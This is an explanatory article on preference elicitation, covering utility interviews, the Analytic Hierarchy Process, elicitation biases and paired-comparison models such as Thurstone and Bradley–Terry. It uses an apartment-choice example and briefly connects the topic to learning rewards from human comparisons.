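# Preference elicitation: from decision interviews and recommender interfaces to learning from human comparisons

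## What preference elicitation is

Preference elicitation means asking people what they want in order to learn it well enough to decide or act for them. Decision analysts, who help people and firms make hard choices, turned it into a formal interview in the twentieth century. Economists use it to estimate how much patients or shoppers value each feature of a treatment or product. Designers of shopping sites build it into their search pages, and AI researchers use people's answers to train robots and language models.

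Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (a POMDP is a model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information), notes that utilities can vary widely from user to user even when everything else about a decision stays the same. For example, tenants can all get walking times from the same city map, but it doesn't show how much each of them minds walking. Someone therefore has to find out each person's utilities separately.

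One shortcut is to let the person state a goal and then search for options that meet it. Brafman and Domshlak explain in their 2008 tutorial *Preference Handling* that this works badly because people seldom know what is available. A tenant who demands 25 square metres within ten minutes of her office may get an empty list. If she asks for 15 square metres within half an hour, she gets a flat but never learns that a much better one was available. A ranking of all the possibilities by her preferences would have identified the best available flat in both cases.

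### The parts of the problem

In the running example, the tenant cares about two attributes of an apartment, the walk to work (0 to 60 minutes) and the floor area (10 to 30 square metres). The example comes from *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods* (Chen and Pu, 2004), a review for designers of decision software. We assume that all rents are equal.

Boutilier's model of the problem starts with a set of outcomes, here the apartments she might end up living in, and a set of decisions open to the system, here which apartment to recommend. A decision d leads to each outcome s with a known probability Pr(s | d), since a recommended flat may be gone by the time she calls. The tenant has a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1. The best decision for her is the one with the highest expected utility:

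EU(d, u) = Σ Pr(s | d) · u(s), summed over the outcomes s.

The system has a probability distribution over the utility functions u that the tenant might have, and a set of queries it can use to narrow that distribution. Each query has a fixed set of possible answers and a cost, which covers the tenant's time and mental effort as well as any computing. A response model gives the probability of each answer for each u.

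Suppose a letting site starts from even odds that the tenant cares mostly about the walk or mostly about space. It offers her a near flat (10 minutes, 15 square metres) and a far flat (40 minutes, 25 square metres) and asks which she prefers. People hesitate, misread and click the wrong button, so the response model puts the chance of the answer "near" at 90% for a tenant who cares about the walk and at 20% for one who cares about space. She answers "near". By Bayes' rule the probability that she cares mostly about the walk rises from 0.5 to

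(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

If the response model assumed no error, the same click would have been conclusive, so what the click shows depends heavily on how much error the designer allows for.

The last part is a use for the answers, which in Boutilier's model is the final recommendation. The use determines how much information is needed. If the nearest flat on the market is also the largest, no answer about trading distance against size could change the recommendation, so asking would waste the person's time. Boutilier therefore defines elicitation as extracting the "necessary" information, which is usually far less than the whole utility function.

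The model also assumes that u exists before the first question and that asking questions doesn't change it. Many psychologists reject this, at least for unfamiliar choices.

### Rankings, values and utilities

A preference relation is a ranking of outcomes. It is transitive, which means that if a tenant likes flat A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. The ranking is total if she can compare every pair of flats, and partial if she can't compare some pairs.

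A value function v turns the ranking into numbers, with v(A) ≥ v(B) exactly when she likes A at least as much as B. These numbers are no easier to produce than a ranking, but a value function with a simple structure can be specified with fewer of them. A complete table of values for ten yes-or-no attributes has 1,024 entries. Brafman and Domshlak point out that if the value of a flat is a sum of one term per attribute, two numbers per attribute are enough, or 20 in all.

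Only the order of the values matters, and this is why they cannot guide a choice that involves risk. Take three flats of the same size, at 0, 20 and 60 minutes from work. A landlord offers the tenant the 20-minute flat today. She could instead hold out for the flat next to her office, which she would get with probability 0.7; if she fails, only the 60-minute flat will be left. Here are two sets of numbers for the flats, from nearest to farthest:

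- 1, 0.5, 0
- 1, 0.9, 0

Both sets of numbers rank the flats in the same order, so they are interchangeable as value functions. But holding out has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 under either set, so she should hold out if the 20-minute flat scores 0.5 and sign if it scores 0.9. A utility function is a set of numbers whose expectation ranks gambles correctly, so at most one of these sets can be her utility function.

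John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist whenever a person's preferences among gambles satisfy three axioms. The person must rank all gambles consistently. Mixing the same third prize into two gambles must not reverse their order. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. The numbers are then unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. An interviewer can find the utility of the 20-minute flat by varying the probability of success until the tenant no longer cares whether she signs or holds out. This method is called the standard gamble. Brafman and Domshlak concede that people often violate the axioms and that their choices depend heavily on how the options are framed.

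Questions about strength of preference cannot replace questions about lotteries, because they do not measure attitudes to risk. The tenant in Chen and Pu's example would give up as much floor space to cut her walk from 60 minutes to 40 as to cut it from 40 to 0, which puts 40 minutes halfway up her scale of value. She may still prefer a certain 40-minute walk to a coin toss between 0 and 60 minutes because she dislikes risk.

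A value function is often enough for shopping, but more choices involve risk than one might expect. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, a traveller who picks a flight is picking a lottery over arrival times.

### Kinds of question

Five kinds of query recur in the literature. On the apartment they look like this:

| Query | Example | What an answer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How many stars would you give this flat?" | A rough score for one outcome |
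| Comparison | "The near flat or the far flat?" | An inequality between two outcomes |
| Gamble | "The 20-minute flat for certain, or a 70% chance of the one next door and otherwise the 60-minute one?" | An upper or lower bound on one utility |
| Critique | "Here is a flat 40 minutes away. What would you change?" "Closer." | A direction of improvement from one outcome |
| Need | "What will you use the flat for?" "I teach the piano at home." | A hint about several attributes at once |

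Comparisons are the easiest answers to interpret. Suppose the value the tenant places on a flat falls by a for every minute of walking and rises by b for every square metre. If she prefers the near flat (10 minutes, 15 square metres) to the far one (40 minutes, 25 square metres), then −10a + 15b > −40a + 25b. This simplifies to a > b/3, so a minute of walking matters more to her than a third of a square metre. *Utility Elicitation*, a set of lecture slides by Boutilier (2014), lists some closely related questions: a person who picks the best of k options has in effect answered k − 1 comparisons, and one who ranks the options also supplies a set of such inequalities.

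Gambles are the only queries in the table that bear directly on attitude to risk. The interviewer can ask for the exact probability at which the person is indifferent, but few people can answer that precisely. Fixing the probability and asking for a yes or no is easier on the person but much less informative. If the tenant takes the 20-minute flat over the 70% chance, the flat's utility is at least 0.7, but the interviewer needs more questions to learn whether it is 0.75 or 0.95.

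Ratings and critiques suit people in a hurry. Chen and Pu describe film and book sites that collect ratings and match each user with others who rated the same items similarly. They also describe an apartment finder that let people "tweak" the apartment on the screen. In systems like this, clicking "cheaper" keeps only the options that cost less than the current one. The click doesn't show how much else the person would give up for a lower price.

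Questions about needs come closest to the person's own way of thinking. A buyer who has never owned a camera can say that she wants to photograph her baby, but not how many megapixels she requires. Chen and Pu report an argument that novices should be asked about their needs for this reason. The system must then translate what the person says into preferences between options, and everyday statements are imprecise. "I prefer a short walk" could mean that any near flat is better than any far one, or only that the nearer of two otherwise identical flats is better. Brafman and Domshlak favour the second reading because it is the weakest and so the least likely to lead to unwarranted conclusions. Under that reading, the statement doesn't help the system choose between a near flat and a far one that differ in other ways.

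### Three uses for the answers

Some people elicit preferences in order to measure them. A health economist, for example, may want to know how patients weigh a treatment's benefits against its side effects, and the estimated weights are the final result. The usual method is the discrete choice experiment, in which respondents choose repeatedly between hypothetical options described by their attributes. Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, call it the most common method for quantifying preferences among patients, the public and health professionals, and found 1,279 eligible papers for 2018–2023. They also complain that papers too often leave out experimental designs and validity tests. This omission is serious when the goal is measurement, because there may be no later decision to expose a mistake. Market researchers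 do similar work, which they call conjoint analysis.

Others ask in order to decide for one person, as the letting site does. They succeed if she ends up with a good flat without too much trouble. Shoppers will tolerate very little trouble, while someone facing a grave medical choice may accept a long interview with an analyst. Elicitation can also support a decision for several people at once. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* treats auctions of many goods, where the auctioneer questions the bidders to find a good division of the goods and does not need to learn each bidder's preferences in full.

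The newest use of preference elicitation is to train a system. Describing it takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) describes the setting as a loop. The program, or agent, observes the current state of its surroundings and takes an action, which changes the state. For a cleaning robot in the tenant's new flat, the state is the positions of the robot and the dirt, and the actions are to move and to switch on the suction. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function gives a number for each state and action, perhaps +1 for a crumb and −10 for a broken vase, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of these numbers over time as large as possible. A trajectory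 is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as one afternoon's cleaning.

A programmer can write a reward function by hand for crumbs and vases, but nobody can write one for a helpful answer to a question. *Preference Data*, a chapter of *The RLHF Book*, gives this as the reason for using human preferences as a stand-in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge examples of behaviour or text, and a model learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions then serve as the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the statistical core of RLHF as a choice model of the type economists already use, with stretches of behaviour as the options instead of products.

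The use has changed more than the mathematics. A letting site needs accurate estimates for the few flats that might suit one tenant, whereas a learned reward has to give sensible scores to behaviour that no one has judged, because training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest. A learned reward also usually pools the answers of many people. The economics survey warns that when those people disagree, the fitted reward can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody openly chose for weighing one person's wishes against another's.

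### Asking, learning from records, and watching

Elicitation overlaps with preference learning, which Hüllermeier and Słowiński define broadly as machine learning with preference data. The data may be ratings and reviews, or traces of behaviour such as purchases. They cite work from 2002 that treated a click on a search result as noisy evidence that the user preferred that page to nearby pages they had skipped. In such cases the learner uses the data it is given, whereas an elicitation system chooses its questions and can use each answer to choose the next one.

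The difference between preference elicitation and preference learning matters most when records are sparse. If no past client of the letting site ever chose between a small flat nearby and a large one far away, a model can't infer that trade-off from the site's logs without further assumptions. A system that can ask questions can ask about it directly. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) covers the two tasks in separate chapters. According to its *Conclusion*, one covers how to estimate a model from comparisons, and the next covers how to select the comparisons worth collecting. A single project can involve both tasks. A company that pays people to compare answers is eliciting preferences, and a researcher who later fits a model to the stored comparisons is doing preference learning.

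A third approach is to skip the questions and infer preferences from what people do. Economists call this revealed preference, and they assume that whatever a person chose was at least as good, to her, as the alternatives she had. But an observer may not know what those alternatives were. The tenant's present flat may be 45 minutes from her office because she enjoys the walk, or because nothing closer was free when she signed. Health economists often cannot use the method, since patients rarely choose treatments in anything like an ordinary market.

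The corresponding method in reinforcement learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists its limits: demonstrations generally do not determine a single reward, they require someone who can perform the task well, and a system trained on them struggles to outperform its teacher. People also often demonstrate behaviour that differs from what they would want from a machine. The tenant may skip the corners when she cleans her flat in a hurry but still want the robot to clean them. To answer a comparison query, she only has to look at two afternoons of cleaning and pick the better one.

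## Interviews that measure a utility function, 1944–1980

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained a puzzle about gambling by supposing that people weigh the utility of their winnings rather than the amount of money. He assumed a formula for utility without asking anyone about theirs. Zhang and Pu (2004), in *Survey of Solving Multi-Attribute Decision Problems*, credit von Neumann and Morgenstern with reviving the idea in 1944. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggested a way to measure utility by interview, and over the next three decades decision analysts built a full procedure on it. They wanted the whole utility function so that they could score any option that came up later.

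### The standard gamble

In the tenant's standard gamble, the 20-minute flat competes with a probability p of the flat next to her office and otherwise the one 60 minutes away. The analyst gives the best and worst flats utilities of 1 and 0. At the value of p where she finds the two options equally good, their utilities must be equal:

u(20 minutes) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p.

Suppose she gambles at p = 0.9 but takes the 20-minute flat at 0.7. She still gambles at 0.85 and still takes the flat at 0.75, but at 0.8 she can't choose, so the flat has a utility of 0.8. If the analyst asks only yes-or-no questions, which Boutilier calls bound queries, and each answer halves the remaining range, seven answers narrow the utility to an interval smaller than 0.01.

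Such choices can yield a cardinal number, one whose size means something beyond its place in an order, even though each choice shows only which of two things she prefers. The number comes from the probability, which already has a scale. The axiom about mixing in a third prize lets the analyst apply that scale to the flats by swapping an outcome for a gamble that she finds equally good.

Suppose she also finds the 40-minute flat as good as a 60% chance of the best one. A landlord now offers her either the 40-minute flat or a gamble with a 75% chance of the 20-minute flat and a 25% chance of the 60-minute flat. She values the 20-minute flat as much as an 80% chance of the best flat, so the gamble is worth a 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 chance of the best flat to her, the same as the 40-minute flat. If the landlord improves the odds at all, she should take the gamble. The two utilities determine this choice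 even though nobody had asked her about it.

A standard gamble consists of a certain outcome, two prizes and a probability. The analyst can fix any three and ask for the fourth. Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, reviewed about two dozen methods, half of them new. The main alternative to asking for a probability is to fix the gamble and ask for its certainty equivalent, the certain outcome that is just as good. If the tenant finds a 43-minute walk as good as a coin toss between 0 and 60 minutes, then 43 minutes has a utility of 0.5. The next coin toss is between 0 and 43 minutes, and its certainty equivalent, perhaps 25 minutes, has a utility of 0.75. A coin toss is easier to picture than an 85% chance, but each answer is used in the next question, so an early mistake distorts later points on the curve.

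In theory the choice of method makes no difference, because both recover the utilities exactly if the person maximises expected utility and makes no errors (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996, *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*).

### From one attribute to many

Most outcomes have several attributes, and the number of possible outcomes grows very quickly as attributes are added. Keeney (1975), in *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, assessed a utility function with eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and the amount of electricity generated. Even with only five levels per attribute, there would be about 49 million possible outcomes.

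*Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), published as a book in 1976, set out what became the standard way round this. The analyst measures each attribute separately and adds up the results. Adding is legitimate only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the person's preferences among combinations of some attributes don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. If flats also differ in rent, for example, the floor space the tenant would give up for a shorter walk must be the same in cheap flats and expensive ones.

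People can easily violate the condition. Zhang and Pu imagine a renter who prefers a kitchen to a bathroom if the flat is smaller than 50 square metres. If he prefers the bathroom in a larger flat, his trade-off between the two depends on size, and no sum of separate scores can represent it.

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the central theorem. With three or more attributes (and some technical conditions), mutual preferential independence holds if and only if the person has an additive value function:

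v(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Each function vᵢ rises from 0 at the worst level of its attribute to 1 at the best. The λs, or trade-off constants, are positive weights that add up to 1. A weight measures how much the person gains when an attribute goes from its worst level to its best, so it depends on how far apart those levels are. If all the flats on the market had between 10 and 12 square metres, even a tenant who cares a great deal about space would give size a small weight.

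With two attributes, the condition requires only that a shorter walk is better at every size and a larger flat is better at every distance. Nearly every tenant's preferences meet it, whether or not a sum can represent her trade-offs, so the analyst must either run a further check or assume the additive form.

### An apartment interview

Chen and Pu make that assumption and give a hypothetical interview in Keeney and Raiffa's style. The analyst first asks whether the tenant would give up more floor space to cut her walk from 60 minutes to 30 or from 30 to 0. She would give up more to get from 60 to 30, so a 30-minute walk is more than halfway up her value scale. She would also give up more to get from 50 to 0 than from 60 to 50, so a 50-minute walk is less than halfway up. The analyst then asks which walk length would make the cut from 60 minutes to that length worth as much floor space as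 the cut from there to 0. She says about 40 minutes, which is the midvalue of the range and gets a value of 0.5.

The analyst splits the two halves in the same way. Her midvalue between 0 and 40 minutes is 15, and between 40 and 60 it is 48. As a check, the analyst asks whether 40 is a good midvalue between 15 and 48, and she agrees. Three more questions produce the midvalues for size:

| Value | Walk (minutes) | Size (m²) |
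|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 23 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 |

Two questions remain, about the weights. The tenant would rather have a flat next to the office with 10 square metres than one 60 minutes away with 30, so the walk has the larger weight. The analyst asks how long a walk would make a 10-square-metre flat exactly as good as the large, distant one. She guesses 20 minutes, but feels "awfully woozy about that". Her answer means that

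λ_walk · v_walk(20) = λ_size.

Since the weights add up to 1, λ_walk = 1 / (1 + v_walk(20)). But she never gave a value for 20 minutes, so the analyst must read it off a curve drawn through her five points. Chen and Pu report weights of 0.61 and 0.39, which imply a value of about 0.64. Joining the points with straight lines gives a value of 0.70 and weights of 0.59 and 0.41. Any falling curve through the points fits her answers, so the weight on the walk could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.67.

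This can decide which flat she gets. With straight lines between the points, the near flat (10 minutes, 15 square metres) scores 0.634 and the far flat (40 minutes, 25 square metres) scores 0.632. If she had said 18 minutes instead of 20, the far flat would have scored higher, 0.635 to 0.631. An analyst who saw this could ask her to choose between the two flats.

The midvalue questions are also easy to misunderstand. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a person whose value for a life is its quality q, from 0.2 to 1, multiplied by the square root of its length in years and by a term for consumption. If an analyst asks for the midvalue of quality, the natural answer is 0.6, halfway between 0.2 and 1. But the definition requires that the person would give up the same number of years, δ, to go from 0.2 to the midvalue m as from m to 1. Starting from 50 years, this gives two equations:

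0.2 · √50 = m · √(50 − δ) and m · √50 = 1 · √(50 − δ).

Dividing one by the other gives m² = 0.2, so the correct midvalue is about 0.447, and δ is 40 years. To answer correctly, the person has to imagine giving up 40 of her 50 years, twice. If she answers 0.6 and the analyst treats the other attributes the same way, the resulting sum may rank her options wrongly even though her preferences satisfy the theorem's condition.

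The apartment interview contains no gambles, so it yields only a value function. An additive utility function requires a stronger condition, which Boutilier states in terms of lotteries. The person must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities for each attribute taken separately. For example, one coin toss might decide between a near, large flat and a distant, small one, and a second between a near, small flat and a distant, large one. Both offer even odds of a short walk and even odds of a large flat. A tenant who dreads a flat that is bad in both respects will prefer the second toss, and no additive utility function can represent her preferences. If the condition holds, the analyst can run standard gambles on each attribute and then a few more on whole flats to set the weights.

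### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

In the 1970s, the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process, an interview that uses paired comparisons instead of curves. The person compares the options two at a time on each criterion, and compares the criteria with one another to set their weights. She answers with phrases such as "A is more important than B", and the analyst converts each phrase into a number from 1 to 9, or a fraction from 1/2 to 1/9 if B ranks above A.

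Chen and Pu's example has three flats, A, B and C, priced at 400, 500 and 600. On price, the decision maker rates A at 6 against B and at 8 against C, and B at 4 against C. The analyst enters these ratings in a table with a row and a column for each flat. Each flat scores 1 against itself, and each reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so B scores 1/6 against A.

The analyst turns the table into scores, which Saaty called priorities, by first taking the geometric mean of each row. For A this is the cube root of 1 × 6 × 8, or 3.63, and for B and C it is 0.87 and 0.32. Dividing each mean by the sum of the three gives priorities of 0.754, 0.181 and 0.065. The analyst repeats this for size, distance and kitchen, multiplies each priority by the weight of its criterion, and adds up the results for each flat. A comes first, then C, then B.

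The judgements on price are not quite consistent. If A is six times as good as B, and B is four times as good as C, then A should be 24 times as good as C. The decision maker said 8, and the highest answer she could have given on the scale was 9.

Saaty devised a test for such inconsistency. Chen and Pu state his rule but not the calculation. Multiplying the table, as a matrix, by the list of priorities returns the same list multiplied by 3.136. The multiplier would be exactly 3 if the judgements on the three options were perfectly consistent. The consistency index is the excess over 3 divided by one less than the number of options, or 0.136 / 2 = 0.068. Saaty divided this index by the average index of randomly filled tables, about 0.58 for three options, to get the consistency ratio, which here is about 0.12. His rule requires a ratio below 0.10, so the survey's example fails, and the analyst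 should ask the decision maker to reconsider. Raising the 8 to a 9 would lower the ratio to 0.09.

Each step of the process is easy, but the number of steps grows with the number of options. With four criteria, three flats take 18 comparisons and ten flats take 186. Eliciting a value function takes the same number of questions however many flats there are, and the function can also score a flat that comes onto the market the next day.

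The main criticism is that adding an option can reverse the order of two options that were already there. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear demonstrated this problem, called rank reversal, in 1983. Suppose distance and size have equal weight, and a tenant judges the near flat four times as good as the far one on distance and a third as good on size. The near flat gets priorities of 0.80 and 0.25, an average of 0.525, and beats the far flat at 0.475. Now an identical flat next door to the near one becomes vacant, and the tenant's judgments stay the same. Priorities on each criterion must still add up to 1, so each near flat now gets 0.44 on distance and 0.20 on size, an average of 0.32. The far flat gets 0.11 and 0.60, an average of 0.36, and moves into first place.

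Saaty argued in defence that people's valuations sometimes depend on what else is available, since a rare object can lose its appeal once copies appear. That is a fair point about hats or paintings, but it doesn't justify advising the tenant to move further from work. For cases like hers, later versions of the process give the best option on each criterion a score of 1 instead of making the scores add up to 1. Adding a duplicate then leaves the ranking unchanged, although adding an option that beats all the others on some criterion can still reverse their order.

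### Long interviews and unstable answers

An interview for an additive value function over n attributes takes at least 5n − 1 questions, or 49 for ten attributes. Each attribute needs three midvalues and one consistency check, which makes 4n questions, and setting the weights takes at least n − 1 more, each to find a pair of equally good outcomes. Chen and Pu's interview about two attributes has eleven questions instead of the minimum of nine because the analyst has to narrow down the first midvalue and find out which weight is larger. Checking the midvalues for size would have added a twelfth.

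Smith and Dyer mention a study for the US Air Force that scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes. Assessing a utility function over that many attributes would take at least 669 questions. The project teams agreed on a general shape for each attribute's curve, such as a straight line or an S, which left much less to ask. *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (1975) describes a software package that eased the work by guiding the assessment and letting users see how much the results changed when they altered an answer. Since the best decision often doesn't depend on the whole utility function, later researchers chose each question by its likely effect on the decision.

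A long interview is harder to justify when different methods give different answers. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people linked questions of two kinds, one asking for a certain amount and the other for a probability. Suppose someone says that $80 for certain is as good as a coin toss between $200 and nothing. If the analyst later asks what chance of winning $200 would be as good as $80 for certain, the answer should be 50%. In all four experiments the two kinds of answer disagreed seriously, and the size of the gap depended on the person's attitude to risk and on whether the questions were about gains or losses.

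Hershey and Schoemaker showed that random error could not produce this pattern. They favoured the explanation that people who have to name a probability treat the $80 as already theirs. They then see the gamble as a chance to gain $120 or lose $80, and demand better odds before accepting it. The certain outcome therefore looks more valuable than when they name a certainty equivalent.

Even the order in which an analyst tries out numbers affects the result. Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998), in *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that differed only in this order. One used titration, which moves the number step by step in one direction, and the other used "ping-pong", which alternates between high and low numbers and closes in on the middle. The volunteers valued life with two sets of symptoms of Gaucher's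 disease, an inherited disorder, using both standard gambles and time trade-offs. In a time trade-off, the volunteer states how many healthy years would be as good as a longer life with the symptoms. Titration produced average utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong. Across both search procedures and both types of question, the average utility of the same condition varied by as much as 0.28.

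Differences of this size can change medical advice. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, an operation that cures 85% of patients and kills the rest has an expected utility of 0.85. A patient whose condition has a utility of 0.80 should therefore have the operation, but one whose condition has a utility of 0.90 should refuse it. The gap between the programs persisted even with practice, when the volunteers repeated the task one and two weeks later. Lenert and colleagues concluded that the interview strongly influences people's utilities and may even create them. Psychologists were already studying this possibility under the name of constructed preference.

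Part of the trouble comes from comparing a gamble with a certainty. Farquhar reports an experiment in which many people preferred $45 for certain to a 50% chance of $100, but also preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $45. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that u($45) is more than half of u($100), and the second implies that it is less than half, so no utility function fits both. When the experimenter pointed this out, most of those people were mildly embarrassed, but very few changed their choices. Farquhar advises analysts to use more than one method and look for disagreements.

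Other researchers changed the questions. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, proposed comparing lotteries only with other lotteries, so that no option is certain. Wakker and Deneffe went further and removed the need to know the probabilities. Suppose a patient must choose between two operations with the same unknown chance of success, p. One gives 10 years of life if it succeeds and 5 if it fails. The other gives only 1 year if it fails, and the analyst raises its prize for success until the patient finds the two equally good, say at 15 years. The analyst then replaces the 10 years with 15 and repeats the question, and this time the patient says 22. The two answers imply that

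p · [u(15) − u(10)] = (1 − p) · [u(5) − u(1)] = p · [u(22) − u(15)].

The probability cancels, so going from 10 years to 15 adds as much utility as going from 15 to 22. This holds even if the patient misjudges p, as long as she does so in the same way both times. Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on life expectancy and on money. People were more averse to risk with life expectancy, but their utility curves had a similar shape, which suggests that the extra caution came from how they treated the probabilities. The method usually takes a few more questions than the standard gamble, and each one asks the person to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a certainty.

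## Choices treated as noisy data, from Thurstone to discrete choice models

Decision analysts saw inconsistent answers to the same question as a problem, but psychologists had been building scales from such answers since the 1920s. If a teacher repeatedly compares two handwriting samples and picks the same one 95% of the time, the samples probably seem further apart to her than a pair from which she picks the same one only 60% of the time. Her inconsistency therefore helps show how large the difference seems to her, and comparison queries are enough to measure it.

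### Thurstone's scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, turned this idea into a formula. He supposed that the apparent quality of a sample varies from one look to the next around a typical value S, with standard deviation σ. The observer picks whichever sample looks better at that moment. If r is the correlation between the two fluctuations, then

S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B).

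Here x comes from a table of the normal curve. It is 0 if she picks A half the time and 1 if she picks A 84% of the time.

In this form the formula has too many unknowns, because every pair of samples could have its own correlation. Thurstone listed five cases with different assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, all the samples fluctuate independently and by the same amount. The distance between two samples is then 1.41 · x · σ, which depends only on how often she picks one over the other.

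In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three samples, A, B and C, each 1.5 times as variable as the one before. An observer prefers B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Case V would make the two distances equal because it assumes that all samples fluctuate equally.

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone wrote that a single observer would ideally judge each pair several hundred times. He also let a group replace the single observer, with each member judging each pair once, and considered this safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices".

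### The Bradley–Terry formula

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural unit of measurement and people judge more easily with only a few samples at a time (Bradley, *Paired Comparisons*, 1982). Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength π and assumed that a taster picks A over B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess players in the 1920s (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, 2023).

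One of those routes starts from utilities plus random error. Suppose the tenant sees each flat's utility u plus an error, and picks the flat with the higher total. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The total for flat A is then below x with probability

F_A(x) = exp(−π_A · e^(−x)), where π_A = e^(u_A),

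and the same holds for B. She picks A whenever A's total equals some x and B's total is below it. Integrating over every possible x gives

P(A over B) = ∫ F_B(x) · F_A′(x) dx = ∫ π_A · e^(−x) · exp(−(π_A + π_B) · e^(−x)) dx = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

The last step works because the expression under the integral is π_A / (π_A + π_B) times the density of a total with strength π_A + π_B, and a density integrates to 1. Dividing top and bottom by π_A turns the result into the logistic function of the difference in utility:

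P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))).

A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. If the tenant prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then A is 2 points above C. The odds multiply (2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 7.4 to 1), so the model predicts that she will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even though nobody has made that comparison.

Thurstone's normal errors would give 89% instead of 88%, and Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice. They differ more when one option is far better. If A is five such steps above another flat, the logistic model predicts she will pick the worse flat once in 150 comparisons, and the normal model about once in 1,000.

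Bradley tested the model on 372 comparisons among four versions of a food product and found no sign of a poor fit. Nobody had compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but the fitted strengths imply that people would choose version 3 in 62% of such comparisons. In his experience, the model usually fitted such data well, and when it did not, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

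### What comparisons leave open

Adding 10 points to every flat's score changes none of the differences between them, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point. They can show that one flat is better than another, but not whether either is good.

These models measure utilities relative to the size of the chooser's errors. If the tenant's utilities were twice as far apart and her errors twice as large, she would pick each flat equally often. This makes two people's estimated utilities hard to compare, because a tenant who clicks carelessly will seem to care less about everything than a careful tenant with the same tastes.

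The standard gamble also has an arbitrary zero and unit, but it measures strength of preference by the odds a person accepts, while the Bradley–Terry model estimates it from how often her choices are inconsistent.

A perfectly consistent tenant is ideal for the standard gamble, because her answers determine a utility for each flat, but her choices can leave the Bradley–Terry model without finite scores. Suppose she compares the near flat with the far flat ten times and picks the near one every time. Under the model, this record has a probability of 0.62 if the near flat is 3 points better, 0.94 if it is 5 points better and 0.9995 if it is 10 points better. The fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which Lester Ford stated in 1957. However one divides the items into two groups, some item in each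 group must have beaten an item in the other. A statistician can still get finite scores by penalising large ones, but for a consistent chooser the size of the gap then depends on the penalty.

The errors must also be random. Errors that push answers in one direction, as titration did in the medical interviews, distort the scores instead of revealing the distance between options.

Even when the scores are finite, using them as a utility function requires a further assumption. They come from choices between outcomes that are certain, so, like midvalues, they don't measure attitude to risk.

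### From one chooser to a population

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer menus. His choice axiom requires that the relative odds of two options stay the same when other options join or leave the menu. If people pick A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then without C they should pick A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. The axiom holds exactly when every option has a strength and people pick it with a probability equal to its share of the menu's total strength.

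The economist Daniel McFadden published his version, the conditional logit model, in 1974. It made the utility of an option depend on measurable attributes, such as the time and cost of a journey. When McFadden shared the economics prize, the Nobel Prize committee (2000) explained that psychologists had regarded choice itself as random, whereas he assumed that each person chooses consistently and that the error represents what the analyst doesn't know about people and options.

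The two interpretations can produce identical data. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utility functions. He had earlier shown that independent errors from a common distribution lead to Luce's formula only if that distribution is Gumbel.

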